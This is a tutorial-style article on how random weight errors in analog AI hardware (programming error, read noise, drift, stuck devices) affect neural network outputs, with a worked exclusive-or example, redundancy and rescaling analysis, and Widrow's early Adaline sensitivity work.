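# Random weight noise in neural networks on analog hardware

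## What weight noise is and where it comes from

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function useful, for example for telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. A digital computer stores the trained weights as numbers in a file, and every machine that loads the file computes with the same numbers. Analog hardware instead stores each weight as a physical quantity, such as how easily a tiny device conducts electricity. No circuit can set this quantity exactly, and it keeps changing afterwards. Weight noise is the random difference between the weights that training produced and the weights that the hardware uses.

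### One neuron in numbers

Most networks run on analog hardware are feedforward networks, in which data pass through layers from input to output and never loop back. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function is fixed and nonlinear; without it, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise.

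Take a neuron with inputs 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 and weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5. Its weighted sum is

(0.8 × 1.0) + (−0.6 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6,

and ReLU passes 0.6 on unchanged. Suppose that the network answers "yes" when this output exceeds 0.5. The margin, meaning the distance between the output and the value at which the decision would change, is then 0.1. If the hardware holds 0.75, −0.64 and 0.52 in place of the trained weights, the sum becomes 0.534. The answer is still "yes", but two thirds of the margin has gone.

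Each neuron in a layer does this calculation with its own set of weights. Together the weights form a matrix, and the layer's main operation is to multiply that matrix by the list of inputs. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, says matrix multiplication makes up 95 to 99% of the operations in running a trained network, so hardware that does only matrix multiplication efficiently can be worth building.

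### Weights as conductances

Digital processors keep memory and arithmetic apart, so data must move between them. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) describes this traffic as a growing limit on speed and energy efficiency. In a neural network, much of the traffic consists of weights, and moving them can take more time and energy than the arithmetic (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*).

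A crossbar avoids moving weights by multiplying where they are stored. It is a grid of wires with a memory device at every crossing. Jon Peddie Research's *Weebit Nano opens ReRAM silicon to researchers exploring in-memory AI* (2026) briefly explains the two circuit laws it relies on. Multiplication follows from Ohm's law, which states that the current through a device equals its conductance times the voltage across it (I = G × V). Addition follows from Kirchhoff's current law, because currents that meet in a wire sum. An engineer sets each conductance in proportion to a weight, applies the inputs as voltages on the rows, and reads a weighted sum as the current at the end of each column.

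Conductance cannot be negative, so many designs store each weight on a pair of devices in separate columns and subtract one current from the other. If the devices reach at most 20 microsiemens, the largest weight in the example above, 0.8, can be stored as 20 microsiemens in the positive column. On the same scale, 0.5 becomes 12.5 microsiemens in the positive column, and −0.6 becomes 15 microsiemens in the negative column. With the inputs scaled to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 volts, the positive column carries 2.0 + 0.25 = 2.25 microamperes and the negative column carries 0.75. At 2.5 microamperes per unit, the difference of 1.5 microamperes represents 0.6, the same answer as before.

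Converters at the edges of the crossbar turn digital inputs into voltages and turn the output currents back into digital numbers. Digital circuits usually handle the activation function. The memory devices include flash memory, resistive memory (ReRAM) and phase-change memory (PCM), and all three keep their state when the power is off. Engineers put up with the errors because the hardware could be much more energy efficient. For networks small enough to fit on the chip, Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies projecting 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a digital AI processor.

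### The sources of error

Digital processors keep circuit imperfections out of their results by representing values as zeros and ones. In an analog processor, the imperfections affect the result and build up as the computation proceeds, as Klein (2025) explains in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*. How fast they build up depends on whether the errors are independent. If they are, the square of a column's total error grows in proportion to the number of devices on the column, according to *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (Xiao, Feinberg and colleagues, 2021). For example, if 100 devices each contribute a typical independent error of 1 unit, the column is typically off by 10 units, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. If all 100 are off by 1 unit in the same direction, the column is off by 100 units.

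**Programming error** arises when a circuit writes a weight. The circuit adjusts the device step by step towards a target conductance and stops close to it. The remaining gap is the error, and it lasts until the weight is rewritten. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), an overview of in-memory computing for language models, describes the usual model of this error, a normal distribution whose spread is based on measurements of programmed devices. Simulations generally draw the error independently for each device.

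**Read noise** differs each time the hardware uses the weight. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) traces it in PCM to two effects: 1/f noise, a fluctuation that is strongest at low frequencies, and random telegraph noise, in which the conductance jumps between levels. These effects are also largely independent from device to device. The amplifiers at the foot of the column add noise too, but it disturbs a neuron's sum rather than any one weight. Many chips feed in an input one binary digit at a time, so they use each weight several times per input. Xiao and colleagues note that read noise partly cancels over these steps, whereas programming error does not because it is the same at every step.

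Lammie and colleagues compared fixed and changing errors in 1,000 simulated runs of an image classifier for each type. Both types needed about the same noise level to lower average accuracy by a set amount, but accuracy varied more from run to run with fixed errors. This is to be expected, since an unlucky set of fixed errors affects every image in the test, while changing errors are redrawn as the test goes on.

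**Drift** is the slow change of a stored weight over hours or days. In the model that *Examining the Role and Limits of Batchnorm Optimization to Mitigate Diverse Hardware-noise* (2023) uses, conductance falls with the time T since programming as

G(T) = G₀ × (T/T₀)^(−ν),

where G₀ is the conductance at a reference time T₀ of one second and ν, the drift coefficient, sets the speed. With ν = 0.05, a device keeps about 66% of its conductance after an hour and 57% after a day, so most of the loss comes early. Drift is partly a shared error. If every device had the same ν, the whole output would shrink by one factor, and multiplying by a single number would restore it. Karfakis and Gupta apply such a correction to PCM. It leaves behind the part of the drift that differs from device to device.

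**Differences between devices** come from manufacturing. Two devices of the same design respond differently to the same pulse and drift at different speeds. These differences are fixed, but their effects can change with conditions. Klein notes that the characteristics of analog circuits shift with temperature, and a change in chip temperature affects many weights at once. Papers classify device-to-device variation differently. James (2022), in *Variability-aware Memristive Crossbars*, treats it as a separate category from programming nonlinearity and errors from the surrounding circuits. *Examining the Role and Limits of Batchnorm Optimization to Mitigate Diverse Hardware-noise* includes it in "read noise", a term most authors reserve for fluctuations between one use and the next.

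**Stuck devices** stay at one conductance and can't be reprogrammed. The fault is permanent and usually local, but it can cause a large weight error. A device stuck at zero conductance sets its weight to zero, while one stuck at its maximum produces the largest weight in the layer, even though the trained value may have been near zero.

Some errors in the surrounding circuit affect many weights. Some designs avoid pairs of devices by adding a constant to every weight to make them all positive, then subtracting the constant's contribution at the end. If the chip measures that contribution with a reference column, any error in the column enters every output. Xiao and colleagues simulated this arrangement and found a large loss of accuracy and more variation between trials.

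### What "5% noise" means

Two models of the size of weight errors are common. Under additive noise, every weight in a layer has an error with the same spread. Under proportional noise, the spread grows with the size of the weight, so a weight near zero has an error near zero. Spread is measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical size of a random error. For additive noise, *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2019) defines the relative noise level η (eta) as the standard deviation of the weight noise divided by the largest absolute weight in the layer.

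Consider a layer whose largest weight is 1.00, and compare "5% noise" under the two models.

| Trained weight | Additive: typical error (η = 5%) | Additive: error as a share of the weight | Proportional: typical error (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.05 |
| −0.40 | 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 250% | 0.001 |

If these four weights feed one neuron and every input is 1, the sum has a typical error of 0.10 under additive noise and 0.054 under proportional noise. With 96 more weights of 0.02 each, the error rises to 0.50 under additive noise but only to 0.055 under proportional noise. Real layers are more like the second case, with a few large weights and very many small ones.

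Whether errors are additive or proportional to conductance can decide whether a network works at all. Xiao and colleagues simulated ResNet50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, on ImageNet photographs. With paired devices and an additive error of 4% of the maximum conductance, accuracy fell from 77.5% to nearly zero. With proportional errors below 5%, the network lost almost no accuracy, as long as a device's highest conductance was at least 100 times its lowest. Real devices lie between the two models. Errors in PCM and ReRAM tend to grow with conductance, though not strictly in proportion, and errors in flash memory are close to proportional when it runs at very low currents.

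Even two additive percentages may not be directly comparable. The 4% in that simulation describes a single device, whereas η describes a whole weight. Subtracting two devices with independent errors of 4% each gives a weight with an error of √2 × 4%, or about 5.7%. Joshi and colleagues put the errors of existing devices at 1 to 10% of the target conductance, which is a proportional figure, but use the additive η in their experiments. Percentages from different papers therefore need to be converted before they can be compared.

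The largest weight also sets the scale for the whole layer, because it takes the largest conductance and η is defined in a way that reflects this. If that weight rises from 1 to 4 and the others stay the same, the same devices produce four times the error on every weight. Karfakis and Gupta's method addresses this effect by transforming the weights before storage so that none is much larger than the rest, then undoing the transformation digitally.

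### Rounding is not random

Rounding also makes a stored weight differ from the trained one. If weights are stored in multiples of 0.05, then 0.437 becomes 0.45 on every chip and at every use, so a developer can test the rounded network before shipping it. Programming error might turn the same weight into 0.45 on one chip and 0.41 on the next. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues do not expect networks trained to tolerate rounding to also tolerate analog errors.

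Analog chips also round values, in the converters that read the column currents, and simulations often combine this rounding error with weight noise. Karfakis and Gupta simulated ViT-B/16, another image classifier, on ReRAM with 6-bit converters one day after programming, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 37.4%. That is a reasonable estimate of how much accuracy an unprepared network would lose on such a chip, but it doesn't isolate weight noise, because the loss comes from rounding and clipping in the converters as well as programming error, read noise and drift.

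### Analog AI chips in late 2026

Most commercial analog AI chips are still prototypes, development kits or announcements. Mythic, whose chips compute in flash memory, raised $125 million in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025). Mythic (2026) claims a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency for a chip it is developing with Honda for cars of the late 2020s or early 2030s, while Honda (2026) says more cautiously that it is exploring the technology. TetraMem reports the first working samples of its ReRAM chip, the MLX200, and planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of 2026. According to Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026), the company has since finished designing a successor for up to 64 million 4-bit weights. EnCharge claims 200 trillion operations per second at about 8.25 watts for its EN100, which computes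 with capacitors, but it has not announced any shipments or published a price or benchmarks. Weebit Nano offers researchers a bare ReRAM crossbar of 32 by 32 cells.

### Many copies of one network

The neuron from the beginning of this section gave a sum of 0.6 as trained and 0.534 on its first chip, both above the threshold of 0.5. A second chip, programmed from the same file, might hold the weights 0.74, −0.68 and 0.46. The sum would then be 0.492, which is below the threshold, so the neuron would answer "no".

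Digital hardware is typically deterministic, so testing one copy of a network in effect tests them all. Analog copies differ slightly from one another, so a test on one chip covers only one draw of the programming errors, at one moment in the drift, with whatever read noise occurred during the test. Manufacturers could train or adjust the network on each chip separately, but Joshi and colleagues object that every network would then need training on every chip before use. The alternative is to train once and then estimate, from the trained weights and a description of the noise, on what share of chips and in what share of uses the output will be acceptable. Average accuracy is not enough for this, because a batch of chips that all perform alike can have the same average as a good batch with a few very bad chips.

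## Gaussian weight noise in a network with two hidden neurons

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A single neuron cannot compute it, because if either input alone pushes the neuron's sum past the threshold, both together push it further, and the neuron wrongly answers "yes" for (1,1). Two neurons in a hidden layer, between the input and the output, are enough. This network is small enough that the effect of every weight error, and therefore the share of chips that will give a wrong answer, can be worked out by hand.

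One such network is

s = x₁ + x₂
h₁ = ReLU(s − 0.5)
h₂ = ReLU(s − 1.5)
y = 2h₁ − 6h₂,

and it answers "yes" when y exceeds 0.5. The constants −0.5 and −1.5 are biases. A crossbar can store a bias as a weight on an extra input that is always 1, so biases pick up errors like any other weight. The network has eight nonzero parameters: four weights of 1 from the inputs to the hidden neurons, the two biases, and the output weights 2 and −6. Without noise, y is 0 for (0,0), 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 for (1,1). Every input therefore has the same margin, 0.5.

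### From weight errors to output errors

Suppose that each weight wᵢ has an independent error eᵢ from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives two arguments for this model. First, if the errors of real devices have a nonzero average, a constant shift of the weights can compensate for it. Second, even if individual errors are not normally distributed, a neuron adds up many of them, and the sum of many independent errors tends towards a normal distribution. The second argument is weaker for a neuron with two inputs than for one with hundreds.

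For small errors, a Taylor expansion approximates the new output from derivatives at the trained weights:

y(w + e) ≈ y(w) + Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the first derivative of the output with respect to weight i, or how much the output changes per unit of change in that weight. The second derivative Hᵢⱼ gives the change in gᵢ per unit of change in weight j. Now average over all possible errors. The terms gᵢeᵢ average to zero because the errors do. The product of two different errors also averages to zero, because they are independent, but eᵢ² averages to σ². What remains is a shift in the mean output:

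mean shift ≈ (σ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ.

The spread comes mainly from the first-order terms. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. Each term gᵢeᵢ has variance gᵢ²σ², so

output variance ≈ σ² Σᵢ gᵢ².

When layers have different noise levels, each squared derivative is multiplied by the σ² of its own layer.

The mean shift comes from curvature and is usually smaller than the standard deviation. For example, a neuron with the smooth activation function tanh, one weight of 1 and an input of 1 has an output of 0.76. At σ = 0.05, the output has a standard deviation of 0.021, but its mean shifts by only −0.0008. The shift grows with the square of σ, so it becomes larger relative to the standard deviation as the noise increases. In the exclusive-or network, the shift is zero because the output changes linearly with any single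 parameter until a hidden neuron switches on or off, which makes every Hᵢᵢ zero.

If the output is roughly normal, the probability of a wrong decision follows from the margin m and the output's standard deviation σ_y:

P(wrong) ≈ Φ(−m/σ_y),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A mean shift towards the threshold reduces m.

### The four inputs

For (1,0), the first hidden neuron outputs 0.5 and the second is off. An error in the weight from x₁ to the first neuron, or in that neuron's bias, reaches the output multiplied by 2. An error in the weight from x₂ has no effect because x₂ is zero. An error in the output weight 2 is multiplied by h₁ = 0.5. The squared derivatives sum to 2² + 2² + 0.5² = 8.25, so the standard deviation of the output is √8.25 σ, or 2.87σ.

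For (1,1), both hidden neurons are on, with h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0.5. Each hidden neuron now has three parameters that matter, so the sum is

(3 × 2²) + (3 × 6²) + 1.5² + 0.5² = 12 + 108 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 122.5,

and the standard deviation is 11.07σ. For (0,0), both hidden neurons are well below their switching points, and small errors change nothing.

The relative noise level η describes hardware better than a fixed σ does, although a fixed σ makes the algebra easier. At η = 2%, σ is 0.03 in the hidden layer, where the largest parameter is 1.5, and 0.12 in the output layer, where the largest is 6. The variance for (1,1) is then 120 × 0.03² + 2.5 × 0.12² = 0.108 + 0.036 = 0.144. The standard deviation is 0.38, so the threshold is only 1.32 standard deviations away.

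| Input | Trained output | Standard deviation | Chance of error, σ = 0.05 | Chance of error, η = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| (1,0) or (0,1) | 1 | 2.87σ | 0.03% | below 0.0001% |
| (1,1) | 0 | 11.07σ | 18% | 9.4% |

The margin is 0.5 in every row, so it has to be compared with the sensitivity to predict how often the network fails. The input (1,1) is vulnerable because its output of 0 is the difference between 3 and 3, and the output weight of −6 amplifies every error in the second hidden neuron. That neuron's three parameters account for 108 of the 122.5.

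Other weights make errors under noise much less likely. With h₁ = ReLU(s), h₂ = ReLU(s − 1) and y = h₁ − 2h₂, the four trained outputs and their margins are the same as before, but at η = 2% the chance of error for (1,1) is about 0.001%. The two networks give identical results in a test without noise. Larger networks can also differ in robustness in ways that a test on fresh devices doesn't show. *Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* (Rudge, Dold and colleagues, 2025) simulated networks that steer a spacecraft. A version with sine activation functions was more accurate on fresh devices than an earlier version with a smoothed ReLU, but it lost accuracy much faster when devices drifted or got stuck.

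### One chip in eleven, or one answer in eleven

The meaning of the 9.4% depends on whether the errors change between uses. If they are fixed, like programming errors, about 9.4% of manufactured copies always get (1,1) wrong and the rest always get it right. If they change at every use, like read noise, every copy gets (1,1) wrong 9.4% of the time. Average accuracy is the same in both cases.

If the errors are fixed, a manufacturer can test each chip once on all four inputs and discard the bad ones. Averaging repeated uses does not reduce fixed errors. If the errors change with each use, there are no bad chips to discard, but averaging y over four uses halves its standard deviation and cuts the error rate for (1,1) from 9.4% to 0.4%.

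Rudge and colleagues apply such averaging to each layer's output before passing it on. Running a layer N times reduces the standard deviation due to noise that changes between runs by a factor of √N, so doubling the precision takes four times as many runs. They trained a network on simulated ReRAM to reconstruct the density of an asteroid from its gravity. With four devices per weight, 64 repeats lowered its error measure from about 0.066 to 0.007, compared with 0.003 on a digital computer. Repeats made little difference for the steering network.

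Real chips have both kinds of error, and tests of a small chip from the University of Edinburgh allow a comparison. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip, a network of 16 neurons in two layers that decides which way an arrow points in an image of 8 by 8 black or white pixels. It stores its weights as the sizes of capacitors, which the factory sets permanently. Raghav and colleagues ran 4,078 test images ten times on each of five chips. Each chip's accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.14% between runs. Software scored 98.65%, and each chip's average was between 0.84 and 2.18 percentage points lower, so most of the variation in accuracy was fixed at manufacture.

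Each neuron on the chip compares two voltages and outputs 0 or 1. In the same measurements, the difference between these voltages deviated from simulation by about 18 millivolts on average. Of the neurons that gave a wrong output, 89% had a predicted difference of less than 30 millivolts. Most neurons in the second layer had differences above 100 millivolts, which helps explain why the final answer was usually right even when a neuron in the first layer was wrong.

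Five chips are too few to estimate the yield, which is the share of copies that are acceptable, so designers simulate copies. In *NNHC*, Schmalhofer, Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich describe a program that turns trained networks into analog circuits. It turns an exclusive-or network with two hidden ReLU neurons into a circuit of 2,321 transistors, which gets all four inputs right in simulation. They simulated a single copy of this circuit without random variation, so the result corresponds to the "trained output" column above, not the error columns. For a larger network that reads handwritten digits, they simulated 400 copies with random manufacturing differences. More than 75% of the copies reached an accuracy of at least 84%, compared with 87% for the circuit without these differences, and a small fraction did much worse.

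Printed electronics vary more than silicon. *Arbitrary Precision Printed Ternary Neural Networks with Holistic Evolutionary Approximation* (2025) reports that the worst copies lost 7% of accuracy on average in simulations with 10% variation in the analog parts. The classifiers are digital, so this variation affects the input converters but not the weights.

### Ten copies of each neuron

Redundancy is the classic way to compensate for unreliable parts. If each hidden neuron in the exclusive-or network is replaced with ten copies and the output weights are divided by ten, to 0.2 and −0.6, the network's output without noise stays the same.

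At η = 2%, errors in the hidden layer still have a standard deviation of 0.03. The squared derivative for each hidden parameter is a hundredth of what it was, but there are ten times as many parameters, so their contribution to the variance falls from 0.108 to 0.0108. In the output layer, the largest weight is now 0.6, so the standard deviation of the errors falls from 0.12 to 0.012. There are ten times as many of these errors, and their contribution falls from 0.036 to 0.0036. The total variance is 0.0144, a tenth of the original. The threshold is now 4.2 standard deviations away, and the chance of error for (1,1) drops from 9.4% to about 0.002%.

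The tenfold cut happens only if the noise in the output weights shrinks along with the weights. If every parameter kept an error of σ = 0.05, the output layer's share would rise tenfold while the hidden layer's share fell, and the chance of error would fall only from 18% to 5%.

The benefit of using ten copies of each weight also depends on their errors being independent. If all ten copies have the same error, the chance of a wrong answer is still 9.4%. If only a tenth of the variance of each error is common to the ten copies and the rest is independent, the chance is about 0.13%, some 80 times higher than with full independence.

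Yousuf, Hoskins and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Ensemble Averaging for Improving Memristor-Based Artificial Neural Network Performance*, tested redundancy on a ReRAM chip with 20,000 devices. Their three-layer network, with weights limited to −1, 0 and 1, classified points in two versions of a yin-yang figure. With one copy of each row of weights, it got 61% right, worse than a simple linear classifier. Averaging the currents of three copies raised this to 72%, within 1% of the software result, and further copies added almost nothing. The method also skips any row that contains a stuck device, whose large error would take many good copies to dilute. In simulations of the chip, the method still worked with up to 35% of devices stuck, though it needed many more devices per weight.

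The usual objection to redundancy is the extra hardware it needs. *Improving the efficiency of DNN hardware accelerator by replacing digital feature extractor* (Mohammadirad and Sojodishijani, 2020) argues that several devices per weight could give any desired precision, but would take up so much area that most of the advantage of analog hardware would disappear. An alternative is to split a fixed number of devices among several smaller networks and average their outputs. In an example from *Committee machines*, a network with 50 hidden neurons needs 846 neurons in total, including inputs and outputs, while two networks with 25 hidden neurons each need 857 between them and almost the same number of memory devices. In simulations based on measurements of three device types, such committees were more accurate than a single network. Each member must still be accurate enough on its own, so a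 network as small as the exclusive-or example can't be split this way.

### Rescaling the layers

Rescaling the parameters seems to be a simpler trick. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's sum by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so doubling all the parameters in the hidden layer and halving the output weights to 1 and −3 gives exactly the same function.

Doubling the hidden neurons' outputs and halving the output weights makes the network more reliable if every parameter has an error of σ = 0.05 regardless of its size. The hidden layer's errors pass through output weights half as large, so their part of the sum of squared derivatives falls from 120 to 30. The part from the output weights rises from 2.5 to 10 because the hidden neurons' outputs have doubled. The total drops from 122.5 to 40, and the chance of a wrong output for (1,1) drops from 18% to 5.7%.

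When noise scales with the largest weight, rescaling the layers no longer reduces the chance of error. Doubling the hidden layer's parameters also doubles their errors, and halving the output weights halves theirs. Each layer's share of the variance returns to its original value, and the chance of error is 9.4% again. On the chip, both versions of the network have the same conductances. Jacobson and colleagues tie the noise in their experiments to the largest weight so that training cannot reduce its effect by rescaling.

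Rescaling one hidden neuron relative to the other does change the conductances, but in this network the best rescaling lowers the chance of error only from 9.4% to 8.9%.

### Where the approximation fails

The Taylor formulas approximate the network near its trained weights. For the input (0,0), they predict no error at any noise level, because both hidden neurons are off and all derivatives are zero. This is correct in practice at σ = 0.05. But at σ = 0.5, the noise in the first neuron's bias is often large enough to switch the neuron on, and the network gives a wrong answer for (0,0) about 6% of the time.

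The formula can also be inaccurate for small noise when a neuron is near its switching point. In the safer exclusive-or network, with h₂ = ReLU(s − 1), the second neuron's sum is exactly 0 for (1,0), where ReLU has no derivative. Weight errors turn the neuron on about half the time, and it then subtracts from the output. At η = 2% the average output falls from 1 to about 0.98. This shift is proportional to σ rather than σ², so it is larger than the formula would suggest for a smooth function. It is harmless here because the margin is 0.5, but a large network has many neurons near their switching points for any given input. For neurons that can only output 0 or 1, like those on the Edinburgh chip, the derivatives are zero except at the jump, so a different method is needed.

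Because a normal distribution has no largest value, the formulas give the probability of failure, not a worst case. When this probability is very small, its accuracy depends on how well the normal distribution describes rare, large errors.

### Does size protect image classifiers?

If redundancy reduces noise, large networks might already have some protection. Fagbohungbe and Qian (2020), in *Benchmarking Inference Performance of Deep Learning Models on Analog Devices*, added Gaussian noise to all the weights in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They set the noise in each layer as a percentage of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. If a layer's largest weight is five standard deviations from zero, 10% on this scale corresponds to an η of 2%.

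| Network | Parameters | Accuracy without noise | 1% noise | 2% noise | 5% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138.4 million | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 93% | 92% | 89% | 69% | 24% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3 million | 89% | 12% | 6% | 1% | 1% |

The 93% for ResNet50 is well above the 77.5% that Xiao and colleagues started from, probably because it is top-five accuracy, which includes every case where the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

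Fagbohungbe and Qian attribute the ranking to the number of parameters. In a larger network, more weights contribute to the output, so each matters less. The three networks cannot establish this, because they differ in much else besides size. The paper also makes a closer comparison between two versions of ShuffleNet with the same number of layers, one with 2.3 million parameters and the other with 1.4 million. With noise in one layer at a time, the smaller version lost more accuracy at most noise levels, which supports their explanation.

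Their finding that deeper ResNets tolerate noise better is less convincing. It too comes from adding noise to one layer at a time and averaging the results over the layers. In a network with more layers, any one layer may well matter less, but on an analog chip all the layers are noisy at once. When Fagbohungbe and Qian added noise to more and more layers of ResNet50, starting from the input, accuracy kept falling until it was close to zero.

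Mohammadirad and Sojodishijani applied proportional noise to small networks that classify handwritten digits. Networks with two hidden layers were more sensitive than networks with one, although they had more parameters. This fits the variance formula. Each extra weight adds a term to Σᵢ gᵢ², so extra weights help only if they make the other derivatives small enough to compensate. Ten copies of a neuron do this because the network averages their outputs, whereas a second hidden layer processes the errors of the first and adds its own.

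Training also affects how well a network tolerates weight noise. VGG16 was the only one of the three ImageNet classifiers without batch normalization, a common technique that keeps the signals between layers within a steady range during training. In *Effect of Batch Normalization on Noise Resistant Property of Deep Learning Models*, Fagbohungbe and Qian (2022) trained five network designs on small images, both with batch normalization after every layer and with as little of it as training allowed. Networks with more normalization layers lost more accuracy to weight noise, even though these layers add few parameters. Fagbohungbe and Qian suggest that normalization makes training steps less random, and that networks trained with more randomness tolerate weight errors better. Part of VGG16's advantage in 2020 may therefore have come from the missing normalization layers rather than its 138 million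 parameters.

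## Stanford's threshold networks and the first sensitivity analysis

Early neural network hardware was analog too. In 1960 Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his doctoral student Ted Hoff built a single artificial neuron about the size of a lunch pail. They named it Adaline, short for "adaptive linear", in *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960). An operator entered a pattern on a 4 by 4 grid of toggle switches, each supplying an input of +1 or −1. Seventeen adjustable resistors held the 16 weights and the bias. Adaline applied a hard threshold, so it output +1 if its weighted sum was positive and −1 otherwise. A change in the sum, whatever its size, therefore affected the output only if it changed the sum's sign.

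To replace the hand-turned resistors, Hoff proposed electroplating. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bernard Widrow* (2013), Widrow recalls taking an ohmmeter to the Stanford bookstore to find the pencil leads with the highest resistance. He and Hoff put a lead in a copper solution and ran a current through it. This plated the lead with copper and lowered its resistance from nine ohms to about a quarter of an ohm. Reversing the current removed the copper. They called the device a memistor, a resistor with memory. The amount of copper on the lead determined the weight. According to EncycloReader's *ADALINE*, the group built its largest Madaline, a network of Adalines, in 1963, with 1,000 memistor weights.

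Training on the hardware compensates for many weight errors. Widrow and Hoff's operator adjusted the resistors until a meter showed the desired output, so nobody needed to know the exact weights. The errors matter when someone copies weights calculated by a computer into a circuit, or when the weights change after training. Widrow and Lehr (1990) note in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that researchers were by then training most networks on ordinary computers. Widrow's group had earlier failed to find a way to train several layers of Adalines and had moved to signal processing for some 20 years. It returned to neural networks in the 1980s and found a training rule for such multilayer networks in 1987. In *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990) then asked how often a Madaline gives a wrong output when its weights are slightly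 off.

### Turning the decision plane

Derivatives are no help with a hard threshold, so the Stanford group used geometry instead.

Treat a neuron's n weights as an arrow w in n-dimensional space, and its n inputs as another arrow x. The weighted sum is positive when the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees. The boundary between the two answers is therefore a plane through the origin, at right angles to w. (With more than three inputs, it is the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane.)

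Weight errors replace w with a slightly different arrow. If the new arrow points in a direction θ away from the old one, the plane also turns by θ. The only inputs that get a different answer are those between the old plane and the new one. They fill two wedges on opposite sides of the origin, each with an angle of θ. A full turn is 2π radians, so the wedges take up 2θ/2π of the space. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction,

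P(wrong) = θ/π.

A turn of 18 degrees, for example, gives a wrong answer for a tenth of all input vectors. Input vectors made up of +1s and −1s can't point in every direction, since they are the corners of a cube. But according to Dzwonczyk's *Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (1991), Hoff showed in 1962 that the corners spread almost evenly over a sphere as the number of inputs grows.

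Suppose every weight has a random error and the error vector is 10% as long as w. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to w, so tan θ = 0.1. The angle is 5.7 degrees, and the neuron is wrong for 5.7/180, or about 3.2%, of inputs. The error rate depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, so additive and proportional noise have the same effect if their ratios are equal. The 10% is on the same scale as Fagbohungbe and Qian's percentages, not the η scale.

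Losing one of 100 equal weights has almost the same effect. If each weight is 1, w has a length of √100 = 10. Setting one weight to zero removes a component of length 1, so sin θ = 0.1, and the error rate is again about 3.2%.

Counting input patterns provides a check on the second result. With 100 equal weights, losing one can change the answer only if the weighted inputs are tied, with exactly 50 positive and 50 negative, which happens in 8.0% of patterns. The damaged neuron is then wrong half the time, so the true rate is 4.0%. The geometric rule gives too low a rate because it allows the lost input to take any value, including values near zero, when it is always +1 or −1. The rule is more accurate when the weights differ in size and the errors are spread over all of them.

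### From one layer to the next

When a unit in one layer gives the wrong output, the next layer receives an input with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign of an input has the same effect on the sum as reversing the sign of its weight, so the geometric rule also covers wrong inputs.

Suppose that a share p of a neuron's inputs have the wrong sign. Give the original weight arrow a length of 1. The reversed weights now count against the original direction, so the length of the new arrow along that direction falls from 1 to 1 − 2p. The neuron's own weight errors, with relative length δ, are at right angles to the original direction and increase the total length to √(1 + δ²). The cosine of the angle is the ratio of the two lengths, which gives

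P(wrong) = (1/π) × arccos[(1 − 2p)/√(1 + δ²)].

In the first layer p is 0, and each later layer takes p from the layer before it. The following error rates are calculated, not measured, and assume random weights and very wide layers.

| Weight change (δ) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 12% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 12% |

Most of the increase comes from the wrong inputs. With a 10% weight change in the first layer and perfect weights in the second, the second layer would still be wrong 11% of the time. When p is small, the next layer's error rate is roughly proportional to the square root of p, so a small share of wrong inputs produces a much larger share of wrong outputs. In the table, making the weights ten times more accurate therefore compensates for only about one extra layer. With enough layers, the error rate approaches 50%, the rate for random guessing.

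Stevenson and colleagues derived an approximation for the same probability in large networks. They found that it rises with the number of layers and the percentage change in the weights, as in the table, but hardly depends on the number of weights per neuron or neurons per layer once these reach about 100. This is consistent with the formula above, which contains neither number.

Extra neurons improve reliability only if they duplicate some of each other's work, which the number of weights alone doesn't show. In the exclusive-or example, ten copies of each hidden neuron cut the output variance tenfold because identical copies all shift the sum in the same direction. The sum grows tenfold, while the typical total of their independent errors grows only by a factor of √10. Random weights contribute in different directions, so adding more of them increases the typical sum and the typical error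 by the same factor.

### Lost, reversed and saturated weights

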